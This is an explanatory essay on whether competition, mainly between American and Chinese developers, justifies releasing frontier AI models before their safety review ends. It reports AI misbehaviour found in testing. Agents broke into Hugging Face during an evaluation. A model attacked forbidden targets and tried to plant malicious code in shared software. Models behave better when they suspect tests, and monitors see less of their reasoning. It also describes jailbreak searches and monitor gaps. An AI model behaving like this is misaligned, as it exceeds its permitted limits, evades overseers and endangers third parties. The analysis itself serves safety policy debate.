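# Rival pressure as a reason to release powerful AI systems before safety review is complete

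## What a safety review involves and how a release can come before it ends

A safety review consists of the tests, safeguard checks, outside assessments and sign-off that a developer's own rules or the law require before it releases an advanced AI model. The tests check for dangerous abilities and bad conduct. Release means making the model available to people outside the company that made it, whether to a few chosen organisations, to paying customers or to anyone who wants to download it. Reviews take time, and other developers are working on similar models in the meantime. Rival pressure is the push to move faster that a developer feels when it expects one of them to reach similar capabilities soon.

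Rivals fall into two groups. The first is companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which compete for customers, staff and investors. Those with the most capable models are called frontier developers. The second is state-linked programmes, which a government funds, directs or protects. In American debate, the phrase nearly always refers to China. A company that comes second loses sales, while a government that sees a foreign programme pull ahead fears for national security. In both cases, the argument for haste is that if a developer waits for the review to finish, a rival will release a similar model first and the wait will have made nobody safer. The strength of this argument depends a good deal on how close the rivals really are.

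### From finished training to public sale

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the steps it took show what a safety review involves. Frontier developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Most of the detail below comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI wrote the card about its own product, and even the outside testers' results in it are OpenAI's summaries.

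Staff start using a model before customers do. This internal deployment is separate from training, which changes the model, and from release, which gives outsiders access to it. For Astra, OpenAI ran a set of tests that could block internal use altogether, then restricted the model for a while before making it available to staff at large as a coding agent. Training, internal deployment and release can stop and start separately, so a delay in one need not hold up the others. OpenAI disclosed in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, that on 28 August it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra after a pause.

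Internal use often gets less scrutiny than release. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who told reporters that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan named no specific case. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

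Tests for dangerous capabilities determine how strict the rest of the review must be. OpenAI's staff measure each model against the Preparedness Framework, the company's written rules on severe risks. The framework has a High and a Critical level for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a stated goal.

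OpenAI began with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%. The company suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data, so it built a second set from flaws made public after that data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a browser to attack and only supervised for safety. Astra took 29 hours to break into a build that lacked some of the normal protections, and another 12 to break into the official version. In biology, it passed the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level and on none of the four for Critical. On self-improvement, it fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which was below the High threshold. OpenAI treats all such scores as lower bounds, since better prompting or longer runs might raise them.

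Testing takes longer than the hours the tests run, because somebody has to build them first. For Astra, OpenAI drew the fresh set of flaws from June to August 2026 and designed one of its main conduct tests after the Hugging Face break-in of July, so parts of the review were at most a couple of months old when the model went on sale.

Conduct tests measure how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. In the conduct test that followed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target, which the model was forbidden to attack, in the surrounding test equipment. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The company also replayed 54,218 of its own staff's past coding tasks with each model. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

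These results may be too favourable, because models sometimes suspect that they are being tested and may then behave better than they otherwise would. More testing of the same kind will not fix this. Astra's written reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Monitors that read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, also caught less of its misbehaviour than they had caught of Sol's.

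Safeguard checks come late in the process because some safeguards can't be finished while the model is still changing. Astra's protections include refusals that OpenAI trained into the model and classifiers that watch the model's internal activity for signs of harmful output. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers afresh for each model. Red-teamers, people or programs that attack a system to find its weak points, then look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. One measured part of OpenAI's automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard graphics chip, or roughly eight days on a thousand of them. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI patched them and continued testing the patches. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met the company's criteria for severity.

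Outside testers usually have the least time. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and fast access to its visible reasoning for two of those days. Apollo saw little misbehaviour but concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on the setting, mentioned that it might be a test. Other testing periods have been longer. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, had about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before that model's release.

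These short visits can reveal problems that the developer's own tests miss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went out of bounds, and among other things tried to slip malicious code into software that other people rely on. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI had found no attacks in its own test, which covered a narrower situation. It is uncertain how much AISI's result means for the real world, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. Outside testers also need the developer's consent. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI before its release, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release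 Testing*.

The company itself makes the decision. At OpenAI, staff write an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the leadership determines whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That phrase leaves room for judgement. OpenAI had one set of results in which Astra kept within its limits better than Sol and another in which monitors could see less of what Astra was doing, and its leaders decided that the first outweighed the second. Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly before deciding its AI Safety Level, which is set on the company's own scale of required protections. A review can also rely on an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases part of its case for low risk on the new model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

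OpenAI published the Astra card on the day of release and has since revised it on three dates in September. It corrected health scores that a faulty set-up had distorted and expanded its account of what the conduct tests cannot establish. Monitoring has no end date. OpenAI runs a system that reads Astra's reasoning and actions while the model works and can pause a conversation. The system does not approve each action beforehand, so harm can occur before it steps in. It also does not cover one of the older interfaces programmers use to access the model.

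### How a release gets ahead of the review

A release is best counted as coming before its safety review ends if, on the day outsiders get access, the developer has not finished a step required for that model by its own rules, or by law where one exists. Continued testing is not enough to make a release early, since testing continues after every launch. Open research questions do not count as unfinished steps either, because some remain at every release.

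The least visible way a release can come before the review ends is for managers to fix a launch date, perhaps because of a product event or a guess about a competitor's plans, and leave the safety staff to fit their work into the remaining days. The staff may still get a result from every test on the list, but they have time for fewer runs, less searching for ways around the safeguards and, above all, less work on fixing any problems they find. Safeguard checks and outside testing are affected most because they have to wait for the final model.

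Dropping a test altogether is easier to notice, but only for people who knew the test was due. A missing test is not always a sign of haste, so readers have to check whether another test replaced it. OpenAI, for example, retired two of its older hacking benchmarks because models had reached the tests' ceiling, and replaced them with harder ones.

A developer can also test an earlier version of a model and sell a later one, so the results describe a different model from the one on sale. How much this matters depends on the training in between. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control its own written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less reliable for monitoring, rose during later training. Tests run only on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, would have underestimated the problem. Testing a near-final version, such as the one Apollo tested, carries much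 less of this risk.

Publishing documents after launch is less serious if the tests were done and the people who decided to release the model had read the results. The harm then falls on customers, researchers and governments, who must judge the model without the evidence. It is worse if the documents are late because the analysis is late. Some outside evidence about Astra came after its release, even though its card was published on time. AISI reported on 28 September, 25 days after the release, that Astra carried out these simulated attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

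Lastly, a company can give its staff (through internal deployment) or selected customers access to a model while testing continues. OpenAI launched Astra in stages. It reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers, with a programme for vetted defenders to follow, and left the model switched off for business customers until their administrators enabled it (The Next Web, 2026). A staged release is part of the review if the company has written down which results would stop the next stage. If access widens on a timetable whatever the tests find, the release bypasses the review, and the stages do little more than slow the launch.

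### What a developer can still take back

These routes matter more because developers cannot reverse every mistake. They can correct many mistakes in a hosted model, which runs on their own machines and which customers reach over the internet. OpenAI, for example, can tighten Astra's refusals, retune the classifiers, ban an account or withdraw the model. But it cannot undo what users have already done with the model. An attacker who used a jailbreak to get a working exploit still has the exploit after OpenAI blocks the jailbreak.

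Giving a model to a few customers limits the number of people who could misuse it and makes it easier to trace who did. Internal deployment involves even fewer outsiders, but staff may run the model with its safeguards off and with access to the company's own systems, so the main worry is what the model itself might do. The developer can switch it off at once if somebody notices a problem. OpenAI has therefore extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use inside the company, including during tests and training.

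Downloadable weights are the extreme case. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the files can run it on their own hardware. The developer's classifiers, monitors and account bans work only on the developer's machines, so they don't cover downloaded copies. Refusals are part of the model, but a competent user can train them away. The company also can't recall the copies. If a test finds a dangerous ability a week after the company publishes the weights, it can only warn people, whereas it could block the same ability in a hosted model that afternoon.

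Models released as downloadable weights need different tests from hosted models, and need them earlier. For some of its biology tests, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which does not refuse requests, to see what the model could do without that protection. This version represents a worst case for a hosted model, but it is close to what a developer releases when it publishes weights, since users can remove the refusals. A developer that publishes the weights before finishing such tests cannot act on the results.

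## How far behind rivals are, and what a release does to the gap

A developer that cuts a review short because of a rival is relying on a forecast of when that rival will catch up. The forecast depends on the developer's lead, meaning how much sooner it reaches a given capability than the rival does. Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 run from about six weeks to more than a year, mostly because researchers measure different things. Some of those measures have little to do with when a developer should release a model.

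### How researchers estimate a lead

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, scores models with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each model the single ability level that best predicts all its results. The gap is the number of months between the day an American model reached a given level and the day a Chinese one did. By this method, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

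Estimates of the lag vary by index. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measured how far the model was behind the US frontier. The lag was about a month and a half on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and about five months on Epoch's index, though the Epoch score came from early results and could still change. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 was good at, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. In hard mathematics, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

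Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. None of the 35 covered hacking, biology or chemistry, so nobody could use these scores to show that a rival had already matched the dangerous abilities of an American model. Leaderboard ranks can't show this either, and a model can rank fifth while still being months behind the one in first place. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports that Chinese models have reached the top five on broad leaderboards, and cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as finding that the performance gap has effectively closed.

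All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. But a developer deciding on a release needs to know how long it has before a rival catches up with the model it is about to sell. Extending the trend in Epoch's scores, scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted in June 2026 that China would have an equivalent before the end of the year, according to *China's Mythos Moment*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

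The dates cause as much trouble as the scores. Epoch dates models by their public release, but developers have them earlier. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, has two dates in Epoch's table: 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and 16 April 2025, when customers got it. A Chinese model that matched o3 would be almost four months further behind if one counted from the announcement. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, the company announced the model on 7 April, and the public got the related Claude Fable 5 in June. (The February version may not have been identical to the one Anthropic announced.)

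ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's estimate of a seven-month gap between American and Chinese models, citing evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out. The analyst scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing at American companies could hide another month of their lead. A careful review therefore makes a developer's lead look smaller than it is, which makes the case for skipping the review look stronger.

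The lag of about four months often cited in the press is for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the lag at 4.4 months in September 2026, close to Epoch's estimate of four. Mozilla based its figure on METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that models can complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. But AISI, which has no such stake, estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. Most users cannot run a model like Kimi K3, which takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and the open models that fit on a single server are further behind.

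Some researchers measure the gap by computing power rather than test scores. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the top Chinese companies, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP concludes that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, ChinaTalk reports. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so IFP's estimate implies a little over three months of lead per doubling.

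IFP then estimates that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, lets Chinese companies close about half of the 13-month gap. That half equals two doublings, or a factor of four. Similarly, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation focused on AI risk, compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Such estimates depend heavily on how one counts the chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes a fivefold American advantage and a lead of only three to six months, partly because many companies and non-AI uses share each country's chips.

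Late in 2026 the gap seemed to be widening. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and that the lag could grow to nine months if American efforts against distillation succeed.

The American lead over China is several times as long as the gaps between American companies. scaling01 found that OpenAI and Anthropic followed almost the same path on the Artificial Analysis index. Their leading models in mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, came out 30 days apart. An extra month of testing could therefore use up one American company's whole lead over another. A company that fears losing customers to an American competitor cannot justify rushing a release by citing figures about China.

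### How expectations go wrong

The United States has overestimated a rival's progress before. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the Gaither Report warned the American government of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, according to the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles and that the United States was ahead. The online guide *If the US slows down AI research won't China just get there first?* cites this episode and an earlier "bomber gap" as evidence that Americans tend to overrate their competitors' technology.

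Two cases chosen in hindsight are weak evidence of a tendency, and the comparison with AI is imperfect. American analysts could not inspect Soviet missiles, whereas anyone can test a Chinese model on the day it comes out. Unreleased models remain hidden in 2026, but American companies seem to have more of them than Chinese companies do, so the American lead is probably larger than it looks.

The closest parallel in AI is the DeepSeek shock of January 2025. 80,000 Hours describes how DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and commentators concluded that China had caught up, but it was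 still slightly behind. Four months later, *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report by the security firm Recorded Future, put Chinese models three to six months behind. Almost two years after the shock, they were still about six months behind.

Other Americans made the opposite mistake and dismissed DeepSeek's claims as propaganda. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, disagreed with them, and his view has held up better than either of the others. He said the company's innovations were real and some were new. He also thought it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two, however strict the controls on chip exports, as Fortune (2025) reported.

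Fear of a Chinese victory persists even though measurements keep showing China behind. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, attributes the fear to six perceptions, which Qian calls the "but China" bundle. Three concern the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern the results (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models and the speed at which businesses adopt AI). In each area, Qian argues, people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, or a few examples for the whole picture.

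Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, though some well-known researchers have returned to China, such as the head of Moonshot AI. Salaries in Chinese labs are about an eighth of those in American ones, and researchers there have fewer chips for their experiments. But the count of 100 leaves out people who never went abroad. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours notes that more and more of them stay there to work.

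China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and data centres with plenty of power still need advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. Qian adds that China generates less power per person, but this matters little compared with the chip shortage, because countries don't allot power to data centres by population.

Chinese and American labs train their models on much the same, mostly Western, text, despite the data advantage that China is supposed to get from state surveillance and access to the Chinese internet. Chinese accounts for only about 1.1% of web content, and the big Chinese platforms keep outside crawlers away. Raw text also matters less than it did, because developers do more and more of their training after the first phase, in which a model learns from raw text. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates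 that this later training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026. It requires specialised data, which Chinese labs have to buy.

The three perceptions about what comes out of AI are harder to dismiss because they concern real advantages, though of a different kind. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that a lead depends on the user and the task. Someone who needs to run a strong model on their own machines without its developer's permission may find that only a Chinese model meets that need. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks which capability a country leads in, by how much and for how long. These advantages may well matter to American policy, but they don't show how soon a Chinese company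 will match the particular abilities that an American company is still testing.

American officials have made simpler claims. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". Trump told AI companies that they could not afford to slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins", as NDTV reported. Sacks's estimate agrees with the measurements, but his conclusion that every month counts also assumes that each month of delay brings China a month closer.

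80,000 Hours also points out that Sacks pushed to loosen the limits on Nvidia's sales abroad, which would give Chinese companies more computing power. It adds that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while shaping policy, which Sacks says ethics officials approved. The companies that warn about China have interests too. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke of King's College London questions why American labs are calling for a slowdown just as cheaper Chinese models undercut them, although she believes their safety concerns are genuine. These interests are a reason to check the claims, not proof that they are false.

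In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. But he also says, in a passage that Qian quotes, that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

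Today's lead may be the wrong thing to ask about. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. That depends on how much of China's capability comes from American work, through copied outputs, smuggled chips, purchased training material and espionage.

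### Having a model and selling it

Delaying a release differs from other kinds of slowdown because it need not slow the developer's own progress. A country has a capability as soon as one of its developers has a working model. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, and the United States was just as far ahead during those weeks. If the fear is that China will gain a military advantage, the American government can use a model before its developer sells it to the public.

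Selling a model also brings in revenue for more chips and lets businesses begin to adopt it, but adoption and military strength change slowly. As Bauschard points out, a higher benchmark score does not produce drones, which also need factories, minerals and trained people. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) explains that export controls constrain a whole industry more than they constrain any single training run. China can therefore produce individual models close to American ones, but it lacks the chips to run as many copies. Selling a model a few weeks earlier or later does little to change that.

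Selling a system also lets rivals learn from it. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, a cycling term for riding close behind someone else to meet less wind and keep pace with less effort. Experts quoted in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compare it to water-skiing, in which the skier may at times move faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it.

### How drafting works

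Distillation is the best-documented way for trailing developers to benefit from a leader's work. A Chinese company opens accounts with an American developer, or buys access from resellers who use overseas proxies, and sends the model a very large number of questions. Toner (2026), in testimony to a Senate committee, cited Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times. These are Anthropic's own counts, and the company wants Congress to act against the practice.

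The company can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains. About 13 million of the 16 million early exchanges came from MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. Chinese models also seem closest to American ones in this area, which matters for safety because a model that codes well by itself can also write tools for breaking into computers.

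A company that is behind can train its own model to give answers similar to a better model's. An American developer at the frontier has no better model to copy, so it has to use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from the ones that work. This takes a great deal of computing power, most of which the follower avoids. In a published experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. A model already near the frontier has less room to improve, so it would probably gain less.

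Afterwards the follower can continue with its own reinforcement learning. This is fairly easy for code, because the follower can test whether a program works.

ChinaTalk lists several other channels. Specialised datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning become far cheaper a few months after the leading companies first buy them. Followers can adopt methods the leaders have already proved. Researchers also read each other's blog posts and talk at parties, and spies may steal secrets or the model itself.

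Only some of the ways rivals catch up require a release. Distillation does, because outsiders need access to a model to train on its answers, but rivals can benefit from cheaper datasets, gossip and theft without one. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how other labs followed after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, and how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

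### What a six-month delay would do

ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held their finished models for an extra six months of safety testing, the delay would probably preserve the real American lead over China and might even widen it. Suppose Chinese companies gain about six months of progress by learning from American releases. The delay would deprive them of roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries might not change much.

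In an example based on ChinaTalk's figures, an American company releases a model two months after finishing it, and a Chinese company matches it seven months after that, so the real lead is nine months. If the American company instead waits eight months to release the model, the lead depends on how much the Chinese company relies on American releases. If it doesn't rely on them at all, it still catches up nine months after the model was finished. If it relies on them entirely, it catches up after 15 months. The actual lead lies somewhere in between. The delay does not shorten the lead as long as the American company keeps improving its models during the wait.

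A delay does shrink the American lead in publicly available models. The public would see a Chinese equivalent between one and seven months after the American release, instead of seven. This may already have happened on a small scale. scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up in July 2026 partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models. A longer delay would probably make Chinese models seem to catch up more often, which would lead to more calls to release quickly.

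### Where the estimate is weakest

Several analysts think that distillation matters less than these figures imply. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that the outputs of frontier models give a follower a useful head start, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes copying as the first stage of a long process, most of which a company must do for itself. He also thinks that Fable 5 came out too late to have helped train Kimi K3. By contrast, ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason why labs with few chips should discover better methods faster than labs with many. If Beren and Lambert are right, a delay would widen the lead by less than ChinaTalk suggests, but it would still not shrink the lead, because the nine-month case in the example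 already assumes that China gains nothing from American releases.

The 6.5-month estimate for distillation is shaky because IFP calibrated it on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments, and other estimates vary a good deal. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. IFP's figures also seem to fit Epoch's, since taking 6.5 months off the 13-month gap without distillation leaves close to seven. But if the real lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk believes, distillation would explain only about four of the 13. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions.

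American companies have begun to make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data, but it expects them to find ways around the new measures. Customers who use a model for coding can still see each step it takes on their own machines.

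The widening gap of late 2026 fits the idea that Chinese companies depend on distillation, but the American government also tightened its rules on renting chips to those companies, which could also have widened the gap. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai delayed its releases for lack of chips. If the defences against distillation hold, each American release will help rivals less, and delaying a release will do less to hold them back.

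Cutting Chinese companies off from American models might help them in the long run. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, has forbidden his AI staff to distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he told them that copying Claude would at best let them catch up with it. Companies that stop copying have to develop their own data and methods, which is slower at first but might eventually produce a rival that no longer needs American releases.

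Leaks are a more immediate problem. A company that withholds a model but announces its abilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, tells its rivals what is possible. The model is also worth stealing during the wait, and a thief who got the weights would close the whole gap at once.

During a release delay, staff keep using the unreleased model to build the next one. The developer therefore keeps its lead, but the risks of internal use continue too. Because internal use continues, ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. The Hugging Face swarm escaped during an evaluation at OpenAI, so delaying the public release would not have stopped it.

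ChinaTalk expects a delay to cost American companies revenue, but doubts that much of it would go to Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But customers already use Chinese models heavily. Tom's Hardware reports that in August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, were Chinese. A six-month delay would make these cheaper models more attractive.

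Lost revenue could also shorten the lead by leaving less money for chips. But IFP estimates that the American companies would have to lose about a fifth of their computing power to lose one month of their lead. A company that waited alone would lose much more revenue, because its American competitors are only weeks behind and could offer its customers a similar model almost immediately.

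## The arguments for releasing before the review is finished

To justify releasing its model today, a developer that knows a rival will catch up in six weeks also needs a reason to think that coming second would be worse than releasing a model it has not finished testing. People in the AI industry have offered at least five such reasons, often several in one speech. Most of them justify something less than a public release, such as continuing to build the model or giving a few chosen organisations access while testing continues.

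### A rival will offer the same capability anyway

One argument for early release is based on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what would exist anyway, given the models that others already offer or soon will. Suppose a rival is about to sell a model with the same dangerous abilities and no better safeguards, and anyone who wants to do harm could then use it. By this reasoning, a developer prevents very little harm by holding its own model back for a few more weeks, so it may as well release it.

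According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic and OpenAI have written versions of this reasoning into their safety policies. The basic idea is sensible, because if an attacker can avoid a company's safeguards by opening an account elsewhere, the months spent on those safeguards have made few people safer. Engineers in nuclear energy and transport also consider marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what already exists, and one principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, provided the added harm is counted in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark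 attacks.

The argument that a new model adds little risk because similar risks would exist anyway depends on what the model is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Against the second baseline, every new model can look like a small step. If five companies in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, all five pass their own test, but the public is exposed to all five increases in risk. A company can also make each increase look smaller by releasing more often. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" problem, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it.

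The problem gets worse if companies also count models that their rivals have not released yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. Other industries don't accept this excuse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

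To use the argument honestly, a developer has to know that its rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. This is hard to establish even for a model on sale, because companies keep some safeguards secret and using the model doesn't reveal them all. Companies also struggle to judge their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

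The rival's model also has to be a real substitute. For deliberate misuse, this means attackers must know the rival's model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold, especially the last. A terrorist might choose a famous model over a more dangerous one that few people have heard of, or use each model for the part of the plan it does best.

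The substitution argument is even weaker for harm that nobody intends. If a model gives bad medical advice, the harm grows with its number of users, so a second faulty model does more damage if it reaches new people. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, two such models roughly double the chance of an escape, and escaped models might also make each other more dangerous. Courts may also reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who gets cancer after breathing asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but in some jurisdictions all of them are liable.

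Of the five arguments, this one comes closest to supporting a public release. If a comparable model with weaker safeguards is already on sale, a developer can reasonably spend less time guarding against the specific misuse that model allows. But the argument doesn't apply to a developer that is ahead of its rivals. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks, so in April 2026 Anthropic could point only to a forecast that an equal model would appear.

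### An illustrative calculation

The harm added by an early release depends heavily on when a rival releases its own model. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a review needs six more weeks and has a 20% chance of finding a serious defect. If the developer releases the model now, the defect would cause 10 units of harm a week until the review finds it and the developer fixes it. The expected harm is therefore 0.2 × 10 = 2 units for each week the model is out early. Once a rival's model arrives, some or all of that harm would have happened anyway, so the developer doesn't count that part.

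| When the rival arrives | Share of the harm it replaces | Expected harm added by early release |
|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | All | 0.2 × 10 × 2 = 4 units |
| Week 2 | Half | 4 + (0.2 × 10 × 4 × ½) = 8 units |
| After week 6 | None | 0.2 × 10 × 6 = 12 units |

A rival that arrives in week 2 cuts the added harm by two-thirds if its model is a perfect substitute, but only by a third if it replaces half. The developer also has to guess when the rival will arrive. If it thinks week 2 and some time after week 6 are equally likely, and expects full replacement, the expected added harm is the average of 4 and 12, or 8 units.

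In the best case for early release, all 4 units of added harm come from the two weeks when the developer had the market to itself. If it had kept testing and released its model on the same day as the rival, it would have added no harm. A developer that believes in full replacement can therefore prepare the release, keep testing and see whether the rival releases its model. It would lose two weeks of being first, which may be worth a lot of money, but that is a commercial reason to release early.

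The example's biggest omission is the good the model would do. Suppose the model brings 3 units of benefit a week, for instance through better medical research. This is more than the 2 units of expected harm, so the public gains from an early release. If the benefit is only 1 unit a week, the public loses. The rival's arrival doesn't change which of these is true, as long as its model replaces the same share of the benefit as of the harm. A developer with a very useful model may have a good case for an early release, but it would have the same case without a rival.

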